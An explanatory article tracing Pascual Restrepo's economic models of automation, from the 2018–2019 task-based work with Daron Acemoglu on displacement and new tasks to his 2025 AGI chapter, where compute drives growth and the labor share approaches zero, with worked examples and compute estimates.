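# Pascual Restrepo on automation and work, from new tasks (2018–2019) to AGI (2025)

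## How new tasks keep labor in the economy: the 2018–2019 argument

Pascual Restrepo is an associate professor of economics at Yale University who studies how automation affects jobs, wages and growth. He began his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2011. In Boston University's *A New Age of Automation?*, he recalled that artificial intelligence then "sounded like this cryptic thing of the future." He did much of his best-known research with Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, credits their work with shaping how economists have understood automation for more than a decade.

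In articles from 2018 and 2019, Restrepo and Acemoglu argued that machines take work from people, but that new tasks can preserve labor's place in the economy. In a 2025 chapter about artificial general intelligence (AGI), Restrepo argued that growth would stop depending on human labor and that workers' share of income would fall to zero. Both accounts describe automation's long-run effects on labor and treat production as a collection of tasks.

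### Basic terms

A task is a unit of work needed for production, such as weaving a length of cloth or checking an invoice. Some tasks only people can do, some only machines can do, and some either can do. Most jobs combine many tasks, so a machine can take over part of a job without eliminating it.

Automation is technology that lets machines do a task that only people could do before. A faster loom in a mill that already uses power looms does not count, because it only makes machines better at a task they already do. New tasks are new kinds of work in which people at first have an advantage over machines. Railways, for example, ended much of the work in the stagecoach trade but also created work for engineers, conductors and repairmen.

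The labor share is the fraction of national income paid to workers. If an economy earns $100 and pays $60 in wages, the labor share is 0.6, and the owners of capital (machines, buildings and so on) receive the rest. Balanced growth is long-run growth at a steady rate with constant shares of income for labor and capital. The labor share in the United States was fairly stable for much of the twentieth century, so economists have usually wanted growth models that can produce balanced growth.

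In many of those models, technology makes all workers, or all machines, more productive at everything they do, so it is hard to see how a useful invention could lower wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo instead let technology change which tasks go to workers and which go to machines.

### A range of tasks, divided between machines and people

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, order all tasks in the economy from least to most complex and give each a number, i. The tasks in use at any moment run from N−1 to N, a range of constant length one. Machines can do the tasks up to a point I, and only people can do the rest.

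People's productivity in task i, written γ(i), rises with the task's number, while one unit of capital produces the same amount of any task that machines can do. People therefore have a comparative advantage in higher-numbered tasks, where their productivity is higher relative to that of machines.

Firms use a machine for a task when such a machine exists and costs less than labor. At wage W, the labor needed for one unit of task i costs W/γ(i). A machine can do the same work for R, the rental price of capital. A task can therefore stay with people either because nobody has found a way to automate it or because people do it for less.

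Automation raises I. Creating new tasks raises N, and since the range has a fixed length, each new task at the top replaces an old one at the bottom that machines were doing. New tasks thus help labor both by adding work for people and by removing work done by machines.

In the simplest case, the economy spends the same amount on every task and firms automate every task they can. The labor share of income then equals N−I, the length of the range of tasks that people perform.

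| | Tasks in use | Done by machines | Done by people | Labor share (N−I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: N=1, I=0.4 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.6 |
| Automation raises I to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| New tasks raise N to 1.1 | 0.1 to 1.1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.6 |

Acemoglu and Restrepo call labor's loss of tasks displacement and its gain of tasks reinstatement. Neither alone determines what happens to wages, because automation also makes the economy more productive. Suppose output is 100 and labor's share is 0.6, so workers earn 60. If automation cuts their share to 0.5, output has to reach 120 for them to earn 60 again. If it reaches only 110, total wages fall to 55.

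How much output rises depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the worker it replaces. If a machine does a $10 task for $2, the large saving raises demand for the other tasks that people still do. If the machine costs $9.90, the worker still loses the task, but the economy gains almost nothing. In their 2019 work, Acemoglu and Restrepo called such inventions "so-so technologies." On this view, workers have more to fear from them than from highly productive automation.

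### Why wages recover in the long run

The calculation above holds the capital stock fixed. Over a longer period, capital grows, which changes who receives the benefit.

Automation at first raises the return on capital because machines have more uses. The higher return encourages saving and investment, and the additional machines push the return back down. In the model, this continues until the return reaches the level households require to keep saving, which depends on their patience and the economy's growth rate. Capital's price per unit therefore ends up roughly where it began. The gain must go to labor, which remains scarce because workers, unlike machines, can't be manufactured when their wage rises.

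A standard accounting relation makes this exact for small changes:

(labor share × wage growth) + (capital share × growth in the rental price) = productivity gain

If the rental price returns to its old level, the second term is zero. With a labor share of 0.5, an innovation that raises productivity by 1% must then raise wages by 2%.

The result assumes competitive markets, and wages can fall for years before the capital stock adjusts. Workers eventually earn more, but they do not recover their old share of income. In the simplest case, the labor share stays at 0.5 however much capital the economy builds up, until somebody creates new tasks.

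### Why automation and new tasks may keep pace

Nothing so far guarantees that new tasks arrive fast enough. If I rises steadily and N does not, people run out of work to do. The 2018 article's central step is to make both automation and the creation of new tasks respond to profit.

Acemoglu and Restrepo assume a limited number of scientists, who can work either on automating existing tasks or on creating new ones. If S_I scientists work on automation and S_N on new tasks, the two frontiers advance at these rates:

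change in I = κ_I × S_I

change in N = κ_N × S_N

κ_I and κ_N measure how productive scientists are in each kind of research. Balanced growth requires I and N to advance at the same speed, so that N−I stays constant. That speed also sets the growth rate. Workers' productivity is assumed to rise by a constant percentage from each task to the next, so the economy grows by continually moving workers into tasks where they produce more.

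Scientists choose between automating tasks and creating new ones according to which is more profitable. Automating the next task is profitable if the cost of having a person do it, W/γ(I), is well above the machine's cost, R. Creating a new task is profitable if the cost of having a person do it, W/γ(N), is well below R, the cost of the machine-run task it replaces.

When a burst of automation takes tasks from workers, they compete for the ones that remain, so the wage falls relative to the price of capital. Because labor is now cheaper, the next automation project saves less money than the last one, and a new task that uses labor earns more. Some scientists then switch from automation to new tasks, N catches up with I, and the labor share rises again.

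Capital accumulation complicates this correction because investment brings the wage back up, which removes some of the extra profit from new tasks. Over the long run, more automation therefore reduces the reward for both kinds of research. The balance is stable only if the reward for automation falls more. If the reward for new tasks fell more, scientists would move toward automation after each burst of automation, and the economy would move further from its starting point.

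The full model has conditions to rule this out. Machines must not be too cheap relative to labor in the long run, since with a low enough rental price the economy automates every task. Growth must also not be too rapid, which limits the number of scientists. The remaining condition concerns the ratio κ_I/κ_N, the ease of automation research relative to research on new tasks:

- Above an upper threshold, there is exactly one balanced growth path on which people and machines both have tasks, and the economy returns to it after a small disturbance.
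- Between the upper threshold and a lower one, several balanced growth paths can exist, and where the economy ends up may depend on where it starts.
- Below the lower threshold, scientists do not find automation worth pursuing, and people do all the tasks.

A stable balance between automating tasks and creating new ones requires automation to be fairly easy, because both activities must be worth doing. When people do nearly all tasks, automation has to be more attractive than creating new tasks, or the economy would not move back toward the balance.

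A temporary wave of automation corrects itself, but a lasting improvement in scientists' ability to automate moves the economy to a new balance with a lower N−I. Stability therefore does not guarantee that the labor share returns to a fixed historical level.

The theory cannot determine how strong the correction is in practice, which is still an open question. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) explain the mechanism in plain terms in a short research brief for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, also titled *The Race between man and machine*. They add that there is "no guarantee" that it is powerful enough.

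Some workers can fare worse than others even when the labor share is stable. Acemoglu and Restrepo extend the model to workers with different skills and find that inequality rises during waves of automation and waves of new tasks. Machines take over the simpler tasks, which less skilled workers tend to do, and highly skilled workers are the first to master new ones. Inequality stabilizes only if less skilled workers can learn the new tasks as they become standardized. The market's balance between automation and new tasks is also not necessarily the best one. When workers earn more than the minimum they would accept for a job, firms have an incentive to automate to avoid paying the premium, even if society gains little from the machine.

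### Workers and horses

In the early 1980s, the Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to farm horses. Tractors had first reduced and then eliminated the role of horses in agriculture, and he expected the same to happen to human labor.

Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that horses had no advantage in new work. Engines took over pulling and carrying, and horses could not do the new work that came with engines, such as driving, repair and running railways. In the model's terms, I rose for horses but N did not. People have so far been able to move to new and more complex tasks, and as long as they can, automation need not push them out of the economy.

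This is a good answer to the analogy as Leontief drew it, because it identifies what horses lacked and fits history up to the time of writing. But the model assumes that people have an advantage in new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo let γ(i) rise without end and let people perform each new task before machines can. If machines could do new tasks as soon as the tasks appeared, creating more of them would not protect workers.

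### New job titles as evidence

Acemoglu and Restrepo use job titles to show that new tasks matter outside the model. The economist Jeffrey Lin had compared successive official lists of American occupations and recorded which titles were new. Using these records for 330 occupations, Acemoglu and Restrepo find that those with a larger share of new titles at the start of a decade had faster employment growth afterwards. The United States added some 50 million jobs between 1980 and 2015, and about 60% of them are associated with the additional growth of occupations that had new titles.

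The correlation suggests that new work is more than a marginal part of the labor market. The new titles also appear before the growth, as expected if new work contributes to it.

The 60% figure compares occupations with one another and does not establish that new tasks created 30 million jobs. An occupation that is already growing for another reason, such as an aging population's need for health care, may split into finer specialties and gain new titles as a result. Some titles are new names for old work. And many of the workers in fast-growing occupations would presumably have found jobs elsewhere if the new work had never appeared.

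### Measuring displacement and reinstatement

Job titles can show new tasks but not automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) try to measure both in *Automation and New Tasks*, using data on about 60 industries that together cover the American private economy.

Acemoglu and Restrepo divide the growth of total wages per capita into four parts. The productivity effect is the general rise in demand for labor as productivity grows. The composition effect comes from shifts between industries with high and low labor shares, such as from manufacturing to services. The substitution effect comes from firms responding to a change in the relative price of labor and capital, with no change in which tasks machines can do. The remainder is the change in the task content of production, which is how tasks are divided between labor and capital.

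Acemoglu and Restrepo measure task content industry by industry. They take the change in an industry's labor share and subtract the part they attribute to substitution. They count the remainder over a five-year period as displacement if it is negative and as reinstatement if it is positive. They then add up the industries, weighting each by its share of total wages.

| Period | Displacement, per year | Reinstatement, per year | Net effect on labor demand, per year |
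|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | −0.48% | +0.47% | −0.01% |
| 1987–2017 | −0.70% | +0.35% | −0.35% |

For the four decades after the Second World War, automation displaced plenty of labor, but new tasks reinstated almost exactly as much. After 1987 displacement sped up, particularly in manufacturing, and reinstatement slowed. The net loss of 0.35% a year reduced the demand for labor by about 10% over 30 years. Productivity growth also slowed, so workers had less of the general gain that might have compensated them.

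Because the method works with a remainder, anything else that lowers the labor share within an industry, such as weaker unions or greater market power for firms, can be counted as displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore check their estimates against direct indicators. Industries that adopted more robots, or that began with more routine jobs, show larger shifts against labor, and industries with more new job titles show shifts in its favor. These checks support the interpretation but don't prove that the annual rates are accurate. The estimates probably also understate both displacement and the effect of new tasks, because when an industry automates and creates new tasks in the same five years, the method counts only the difference.

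Even with this allowance, the figures for 1987–2017 do not easily fit a simple reading of the 2018 mechanism. Faster automation should have made new tasks more attractive to develop and so increased reinstatement, but reinstatement fell by a quarter. The correction may be slow, or automation may have become permanently easier relative to the creation of new tasks, in which case the model implies a lower labor share. Acemoglu and Restrepo also point to the American tax code, which subsidizes equipment and taxes employment, giving firms a reason to automate even where the machine is barely better than the worker. The decomposition cannot distinguish between these explanations, but Restrepo's own numbers already showed weaker reinstatement six years before he wrote about AGI.

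## Why growth no longer needs labor under AGI: the 2025 model

In the 2018 model, people kept a place in production because they could do each new task before machines could. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo studies an economy in which computers can learn to do every kind of useful work. He finds that such an economy eventually grows at the same rate as its computing power.

Restrepo finished a first draft in July 2025, and the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) issued it as a working paper in October. It is also a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), edited by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. The editors asked contributors to assume that transformative AI exists and work out what follows, so Restrepo's chapter contains no estimate of whether or when AGI will arrive.

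Restrepo discloses that he has been a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 9, 2025. The council advises Anthropic, an AI developer, on AI's effects on labor markets, growth and society. Hendrick (2025), in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*, reports that it has ten members, including Korinek. This affiliation matters more for the chapter's premises than for its results, because Anthropic has a commercial interest in the idea that AGI is achievable, while anyone can check the proofs.

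### The two premises

The model again treats production as a collection of tasks. One worker does one unit of a task in a given period, and a computer can do the same amount by using α units of compute. The quantity of task i is therefore

X_i = L_i + Q_i/α_i

where L_i is the number of people doing the task and Q_i is the compute devoted to it. If α is infinite, no amount of compute can replace a worker.

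Restrepo's first premise is that the economy develops AGI, which he defines as knowing how to do every economically valuable kind of work with a finite amount of compute. In the notation above, α becomes finite for every task. An economy could have AGI in this sense but too little compute to use it widely.

"Every kind of work" includes physical and social work. For physical work, Restrepo treats Q as a bundle of computation and energy, with computers controlling machines. For social work, he argues that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that is as good as the world's best, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and he doubts that many patients would still insist on a human. If they did prefer a human, α would be high but still finite.

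The model's conclusion depends on the premise that every essential task can be automated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that labor can keep a positive share of income if even one essential physical task remains impossible to automate.

The second premise is that compute, Q, grows without limit. Restrepo bases it on the historical record, including Moore's law, the long-running trend toward more powerful chips. His results require only that Q become large enough, not that it be infinite.

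### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Output can grow without limit only if bottleneck work expands or becomes infinitely valuable. Restrepo suggests this work might include feeding and sheltering people, producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, advancing science, delivering goods and providing national security.

Supplementary work can stay fixed while output grows, and its price does not rise without limit. Restrepo suggests that this category may include arts and crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support, judicial work and academic economics. He called this work "accessory" in his first draft.

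The price condition matters because a shortage can hold back growth even when the supply never runs out. Suppose a country keeps the same number of judges while its economy grows. Judging is supplementary if the price of a judge's time levels off, and a bottleneck if it rises forever. Restrepo offers his lists only as illustrations, since the boundary between the two depends on what people will want and what problems they will face.

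His first result is that the economy eventually automates every bottleneck. Since α is finite for all tasks, the economy could split its compute evenly among them and output would rise in proportion to Q, so output can grow without limit. If people alone continued to do some bottleneck task, the number of workers would limit how much of it they could do, and by definition the value of one more unit would rise without limit. The cost of producing that unit with compute would not, because compute becomes no more valuable as it becomes more plentiful. At some point the value would exceed the cost, and firms would automate the task.

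This seems to conflict with comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two countries can both gain from trade if each concentrates on what it produces at the lowest relative cost, even if one country is better at everything. In his conference slides, Restrepo considers an economy in which AI makes bread and people make wine. As compute grows, the supply of bread rises but the supply of wine does not. People with more bread than they can use offer more and more of it for a bottle of wine, until using compute to make wine is worth more than using it to make more bread.

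In Ricardo's theory, when one country is much larger than the other, the large country may produce both goods while the small one specializes. Under AGI, people likewise still specialize in the work where they save the most compute, but no essential work is done only by people anymore.

### From multiplication to addition

Once compute does part of every task, labor can be measured in units of compute. A worker in a task with α = 4 saves four units, which the economy can use elsewhere, so adding that worker is equivalent to adding four units of compute.

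Take first the case where all work is a bottleneck. Total resources, measured in compute, are Q plus the sum of α_i × L_i over all tasks. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. The highest possible output is then proportional to total resources:

Y = A × (Q + sum of α_i × L_i)

A is the additional output from one more unit of compute. Output is highest when each worker does the most compute-intensive task that the worker's skill allows. The compute needed to replicate a worker in that task is the worker's compute-equivalent units, or CEU. This gives

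Y = A × (Q + sum of CEU × workers)

where the sum runs over the different skills. In a competitive market, a unit of compute earns A and a worker earns A × CEU.

In a small example economy, 100 workers can each do either of two tasks. Output is √(X₁ × X₂), where X₁ and X₂ are the quantities of the two tasks. Before AGI, output is highest when 50 people do each task, which gives an output of √(50 × 50) = 50 and a wage of 0.5.

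With AGI, the compute costs are 1 for the first task and 4 for the second. The workers all choose the second task, where each saves four units of compute, so their CEU is 4 and together they count as 400 units. If R stands for total resources, Q + 400, it is best to devote half to each task:

X₁ = R/2, X₂ = (R/2)/4 = R/8, and Y = √(R²/16) = R/4

A is therefore 1/4 and the wage is 1/4 × 4 = 1. The formula holds once Q reaches 400.

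| Compute (Q) | Total resources (Q + 400) | Output | Total wages | Income from compute | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 800 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 3,600 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 39,600 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |

Workers earn a wage of 1, twice what they earned before AGI, but that wage stays constant while output rises fiftyfold, so their share of income approaches zero.

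The wage stops rising once compute can do both tasks, because compute and labor then add to output separately. One more worker adds 1 to output whether Q is 400 or 39,600. If only people could do the second task, output would be √(Q × 100), and more compute would make every worker more valuable.

The chapter's title refers to the same change. If half the workers in the example had quit before AGI, output would have fallen by half. If half of them quit at Q = 39,600, output would fall from 10,000 to 9,950. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people would matter more than this because AI's work still needs human oversight.

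Almost all income in such an economy goes to whoever owns the compute. Restrepo mentions sharing it through a universal income, or by treating compute as a public resource and distributing the returns.

### What supplementary work adds

When some work is supplementary, firms may never automate it. Output then has an additional term, N, for the workers whose most compute-intensive task remains a human one:

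Y = A × (Q + sum of CEU × other workers) + N

Suppose the small economy also has 20 musicians. Each adds 0.5 to output, no matter how rich everyone else becomes, and replicating one musician's work takes 10 units of compute. Those 10 units would produce 2.5 elsewhere, so no firm will use them for music. The musicians keep their jobs and earn 0.5 each. At Q = 39,600, they raise output from 10,000 to 10,010.

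If people valued music more, musicians would earn more, but never above 2.5, because at that wage automating their work would be profitable. Supplementary work can thus provide stable jobs but not endlessly rising wages. According to Restrepo, people keep doing this work because so many workers are available for it that their wages are too low to justify using compute instead.

Restrepo raises the "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work is supplementary and that compute will go to problems such as fusion energy and defense against asteroids. Lichtenberg concludes from this that AGI won't automate most jobs. The model does not establish that, because it does not determine how much work is supplementary.

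Work that people value because a human does it, such as sport, is a harder case for the model. Restrepo answers that live sport competes with AI-generated entertainment and is unlikely to be a bottleneck. He adds that even if everyone came to regard some art form as infinitely valuable, it would support growing wages for only a select few.

### Why total wages don't fall below their starting point

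Restrepo argues that total wages under AGI are always at least as high as in an economy with no AGI and no compute.

Restrepo imagines a "no-AGI zone" where a representative 1% of workers produce exactly as people did before AGI. With constant returns to scale, they produce 1% of the old output, which equals 1% of the old total wages. The rest of the economy loses those workers' contribution, which in a competitive market equals 1% of current total wages. If the zone produced more than the rest lost, moving people into it would raise output, but a competitive economy already produces as much as it can. Current wages must therefore be at least as high as the old ones.

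In the example, one worker who moves to the zone produces 0.5 there, and the AGI economy loses 1.

The guarantee applies to workers as a group, so people with a particular skill can still end up poorer. It also assumes that compute and labor are the only scarce resources. If production also needs land, the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for it, and the argument no longer holds for wages alone. Restrepo replies that wages and land rents together would still rise, and that AGI could help expand the supply of land and energy.

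### Gradual and jagged transitions

How wages reach their long-run level depends on whether compute or algorithms are scarcer. Restrepo examines the two extremes, though an actual transition could combine them.

In a compute-binding transition, the algorithms exist before there is enough compute to make them worth using. In the small economy, suppose AGI can do both tasks from the start and compute grows gradually from zero:

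- Until Q reaches 100, compute takes over the first task and workers gradually move to the second. The wage stays at 0.5.
- Between 100 and 400, all the workers do the second task, and additional compute in the first makes their work more valuable. The wage climbs to 1.
- From 400 on, compute is cheap enough to use in the second task as well, and the wage stops rising.

In the full model, with many skills, a worker's wage can fall for a while as firms automate one of the worker's tasks, but it never drops suddenly. Total wages rise throughout.

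In an algorithm-binding transition, compute is plentiful and firms automate a task as soon as they know how. Suppose the small economy already has 3,600 units of compute but no algorithm for either task, so the wage is 0.5. When someone finds out how to automate the first task, output jumps from 50 to 600 and the wage from 0.5 to 3, because only people can do the second task and compute has made it very valuable. When an algorithm for the second task arrives, output rises to 1,000, but the wage falls to 1.

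The workers are still better off than at the beginning, but they have lost two thirds of their income at once. Restrepo shows that in this kind of transition, automating the last task open to a group of workers always cuts their wage. They had earned a premium because nobody had yet learned to automate their work. Inequality can therefore rise sharply while some workers still earn such premiums and others have lost theirs. Restrepo regards helping workers share these risks as a central policy question.

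### AGI in science

In the model so far, growth comes only from more compute. Restrepo also considers an economy where AGI does scientific research, which raises the level of technology, Z, and makes all other resources more productive. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology advances.

Without AGI, the number of scientists limits research, so long-run progress depends on population growth. Once compute can do all scientific work, research effort grows at the same rate as compute, g_Q. Technology then grows at g_Q/β, and output benefits from both:

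growth of output = g_Q × (1 + 1/β)

If compute grows by 20% a year and β is 2, technology grows by 10% and output by 30%. This can continue even if the population shrinks.

Growth is faster than before but does not explode, because the economy grows at a constant rate as long as compute does. The model takes the growth rate of compute as given, so better technology does not speed up the production of chips.

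Restrepo also finds that an economy starting below its scientific potential should at first devote an especially large share of its compute to research. That could make the transition gentler for workers, because compute used for science is not available to replace them.

### How much compute there is

Restrepo measures compute in flops, the number of arithmetic operations that computers can perform per second. He puts the world's capacity at about 10^15 in 1980, 10^18 in 2007 and 10^21 today, and cites estimates that it could eventually reach 10^54. One human brain performs the equivalent of perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 flops.

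Lichtenberg wrongly gives 10^18 as the figure for all human brains combined. The total for about 8 billion people is roughly 10^26 to 10^28. If computers eventually reached 10^54, human brains would account for at most about one part in 10^26 of all computation, which is why Restrepo expects the labor share to become negligible.

The same figures imply that AGI's arrival alone would not have this effect, because computers, at 10^21 flops, have at most about a hundred-thousandth of the combined capacity of human brains. Brain capacity is only a stand-in for CEU, since an algorithm might need much more or much less computation than a person to do the same work.

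Restrepo bases his figure for today on an estimate for early 2023, and computing capacity has grown since. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the research group Epoch AI counts AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100 processors. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates one H100 at about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second, which gives a total of about 3 × 10^22 operations per second.

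Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, given Restrepo's range, AI chips would match the computing power of all human brains in about 7 to 11 years. A slower rate may be more realistic. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which would put the match 9 to 14 years away.

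## Which assumptions changed between 2018 and 2025

Restrepo's chapter on AGI keeps much of the 2018 model. Production still consists of tasks, within a task people and machines can replace each other, and firms choose whichever costs less. The two models reach different conclusions about labor's share of income because they differ on five assumptions.

| | 2018 model | 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
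| New work | People can do it before machines can | Compute can do all work at a finite cost |
| List of tasks | Changes as new tasks replace old ones | Stays fixed |
| People's advantage over machines | Rises with each new task, without limit | Settles at a finite level in every task |
| Innovation | Responds to wages and the price of capital | Comes from outside the model |
| Scarce factor in the long run | Labor | Compute |

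### How the assumptions work

In the 2018 model, people do some tasks because machines cannot do them, and others because automating them would cost more. Under AGI, machines can do every task, so people keep a task only when automating it would cost more. If a judge still has a job, for example, it is because the compute needed to replace her is worth more in other uses.

Both models measure people's advantage in much the same way, by what it takes to replace a worker. In the 2018 model, a machine produces one unit of any task it can do and a worker produces γ(i) units of task i, so replacing the worker takes γ(i) machines. In the 2025 model, it takes α units of compute. Acemoglu and Restrepo let γ(i) rise without limit, so each new task widens people's lead. In the 2025 model, α settles at a finite value for every task. The number of tasks is also finite, so no worker can ever be worth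 more compute than the most compute-intensive task requires.

Restrepo defines the list as all forms of productive work. Read broadly, that definition could include jobs that nobody does yet, so new kinds of work might still appear under AGI, but computers would be able to do them too.

The fixed list also affects timing. In Restrepo's first premise, each task has a date by which computers can do it. Because the list is finite, machines can do every task after the last of these dates. If the list kept growing, that point might never come, even if every task had a date. The 2018 model works this way, since machines eventually become able to do each task, but by then people have moved on to newer ones.

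In the 2018 model, a fall in wages created a reason to invent new work for people. That incentive is absent from the 2025 model, where neither algorithms nor compute responds to wages. Even when AGI does scientific research, the resulting technology raises the productivity of compute and labor equally, and researchers cannot choose technologies that favor workers.

In the 2018 model, labor gains from automation because it stays scarce while capital accumulates. The accounting relation behind that result divides a productivity gain between wages and the price of capital, and it also helps explain the 2025 model. In the long run under AGI, without further scientific progress, wages and the price of compute are both constant, so the productivity gain must be zero. The economy grows only because it has more compute, and the owners of that compute receive the additional income.

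### Full automation in the 2018 model

Acemoglu and Restrepo described an economy without a role for labor long before the AGI chapter. In *The Race Between Machine and Man* (2016), the working-paper version of the 2018 article, they found that the economy automates all tasks if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run.

Proposition 4 of the 2018 article covers the ways in which the economy can grow steadily. Its case (i), full automation, has two conditions:

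- Automation keeps pace with new tasks so closely that machines can do each one as soon as it appears. In the model's terms, N−I is zero, whereas on the paths where people keep some tasks it is constant but positive.
- People discount the future little, meaning that they value later consumption almost as much as present consumption. They therefore keep saving even when the return is low, and capital becomes cheap enough for firms to use in every task.

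Output is then linear in capital, so doubling the number of machines doubles output, and the labor share is zero.

Workers can be measured in machines, as Restrepo later measured them in compute. A worker in the newest task is worth γ(N) machines, and γ(N) rises as new tasks appear. Labor's share can shrink to zero only if the stock of machines grows faster than γ(N), which requires people to be patient enough to keep saving.

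Acemoglu and Restrepo called this outcome Leontief's "horse equilibrium," after his comparison of workers with farm horses. They concentrated instead on balanced growth in which people keep part of the work. In their brief for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, they ask why two centuries of automation left labor's share broadly stable, a stability that full automation could not explain. They also warn that an economy could, at least in theory, invest so much in automation that the result for labor would be "disastrous."

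The 2025 chapter's assumptions bring the economy close to case (i). With AGI, machines can do every task, and the assumption that compute grows without limit replaces the condition on saving. A labor share of zero, which was only a possible outcome in 2018, therefore became the main result in 2025.

The later chapter adds that people still work in such an economy, for wages that depend on how much compute their work saves. Those wages can keep rising if AGI does scientific research, because better technology makes compute and labor more valuable at the same rate. Restrepo's equations imply that wages then grow at g_Q/β, the growth rate of technology. In the earlier example, where output grows by 30% a year, wages grow by 10% a year, even though workers' share of income approaches zero.

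### What new tasks would have to achieve

Restrepo does not discuss what would make new tasks important again under AGI, but his formula for the labor share implies an answer. Once the economy has automated all bottleneck work, labor's share of income is at most

human CEU / (Q + human CEU)

where human CEU is the sum of CEU × workers over all skills. If Q grows and human CEU does not, this limit falls toward zero. With a constant population, the labor share can hold steady in the long run only if new tasks raise the CEU of the average worker as fast as compute grows.

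In the small economy from the AGI model, 100 workers have a CEU of 4 each, or 400 units together, and they earn half of all income when Q is also 400. If Q grows to 39,600, they can keep their half only if each of them is worth 396 units. The most valuable work a person can do would have to take 99 times as much compute to replicate. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as sales of AI computing capacity have grown recently, this would have to happen in roughly five years. Better algorithms would make it harder still, because they reduce the compute needed to replace a person.

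New tasks alone would therefore not be enough to keep the labor share from falling. A new task that takes less compute than the work people already do leaves their CEU unchanged. Even a large, one-time increase in CEU only delays the fall.

New tasks could also help if computers took some time to learn each one. Until they did, α would be infinite for the newest tasks, and people doing the essential ones could earn the kind of premium Restrepo describes in an algorithm-binding transition. A steady supply of such tasks would restore the 2018 mechanism. But an economy that always had some essential work its computers couldn't yet do would not have AGI by Restrepo's definition. The dispute would then be about whether his first premise ever comes true, and his results would be unaffected.

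Making innovation respond to wages might not help workers either. When workers earn 1% of income, an invention that doubles their productivity raises output by about 1%, nearly the same as a 1% increase in compute. As labor's share falls, inventors have less reason to make workers more productive, unless doing so costs very little. This is also an inference from Restrepo's model, which leaves out the direction of innovation.

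### From 2018 to 2023

In the years between the two models, Restrepo and Acemoglu mostly wrote about technology that automates some tasks and leaves others to people. In that setting, the kind of technology firms develop matters a great deal.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) identify obstacles that slow the economy's adjustment to automation and reduce the productivity gains from it. Workers may lack the skills that new technologies require. Firms may also automate too quickly, possibly at the expense of other technologies that would raise productivity more. In 2019, the paper became a chapter in an NBER volume on the economics of AI.

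In *The wrong kind of AI?*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) apply the argument to AI, which they describe as a technology platform that can either automate tasks or create new ones. Whether AI helps workers then depends on what its developers use it for. This choice matters much less under Restrepo's later definition of AGI, because a system that can do all valuable work can also do the new tasks it helps to create.

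Restrepo wrote his next major statement, *Automation* (2023), alone, as a survey for the *Annual Review of Economics*. Its model is already close in form to the one in the AGI chapter. The list of tasks is fixed, and new automation technology arrives from outside the model. The cost of using capital for a task is in effect infinite before the technology exists and finite afterwards, just as α changes from infinite to finite in the AGI chapter. In a footnote, Restrepo mentions that the model could be extended so that automation results from investment in research, as in 2018.

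Two of the five differences in the table therefore predate Restrepo's work on AGI. He had already assumed that the list of tasks was fixed and that innovation came from outside the model. These assumptions made it easier to study the effects of automating particular tasks, and they aren't evidence that he had stopped believing in new tasks.

The survey still differs from the AGI chapter in how it treats capital. In the survey, firms can obtain equipment for a task at a constant cost, so using more of it in one place does not leave less for another. In the AGI chapter, compute is limited at any moment, so each use takes it away from some other use. This is why human work keeps its value even when computers can do all of it.

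Restrepo also changed how he handles customers who prefer to deal with a person. In the survey, he suggests treating human and machine service as different products. In the AGI chapter, he assumes that enough additional compute can make up for the missing human contact, so AGI can still do such work, although it has a high α. This is a substantial change, because a service that only a person could provide would be an exception to AGI.

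Much of the survey concerns evidence, including a study by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross of American telephone operators between 1920 and 1940. When a city switched to mechanical exchanges, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. Existing operators' employment later fell by 8 percentage points, and those who found other work often had to accept lower pay. Employment did not fall among women who entered the labor market afterwards, although some may have earned less.

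The younger women did better because there was still clerical and other work that machines could not do. Under AGI, people could still change jobs, but computers could also do every job they moved to. The case supports Restrepo's account of ordinary automation but is little evidence about an economy where all work can be automated.

Restrepo wrote that research could not yet clearly show what share of workers' tasks firms had automated in the previous ten years, or whether automation had accelerated since the 1980s.

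He has also continued to study ordinary automation since writing about AGI. His profile on the website of MIT's Stone Center on Inequality and Shaping the Future of Work lists a paper on automation's effects on wages, inequality and productivity. The paper first appeared in May 2024, and its latest version is from November 2025, a month after the AGI working paper.

### How Restrepo describes the break

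In the AGI chapter, Restrepo presents his analysis as a complement to earlier work, including his 2019 chapter with Acemoglu. He writes that he builds on task models and cites the 2018 article as one of them. The break he describes is between the economy before AGI and after it.

In Restrepo's account, human skill is the main driver of output before AGI, and wages reflect the scarcity of the skills needed for bottleneck work. Under AGI, compute drives output, and wages reflect what it would cost to reproduce a person's work with computers.

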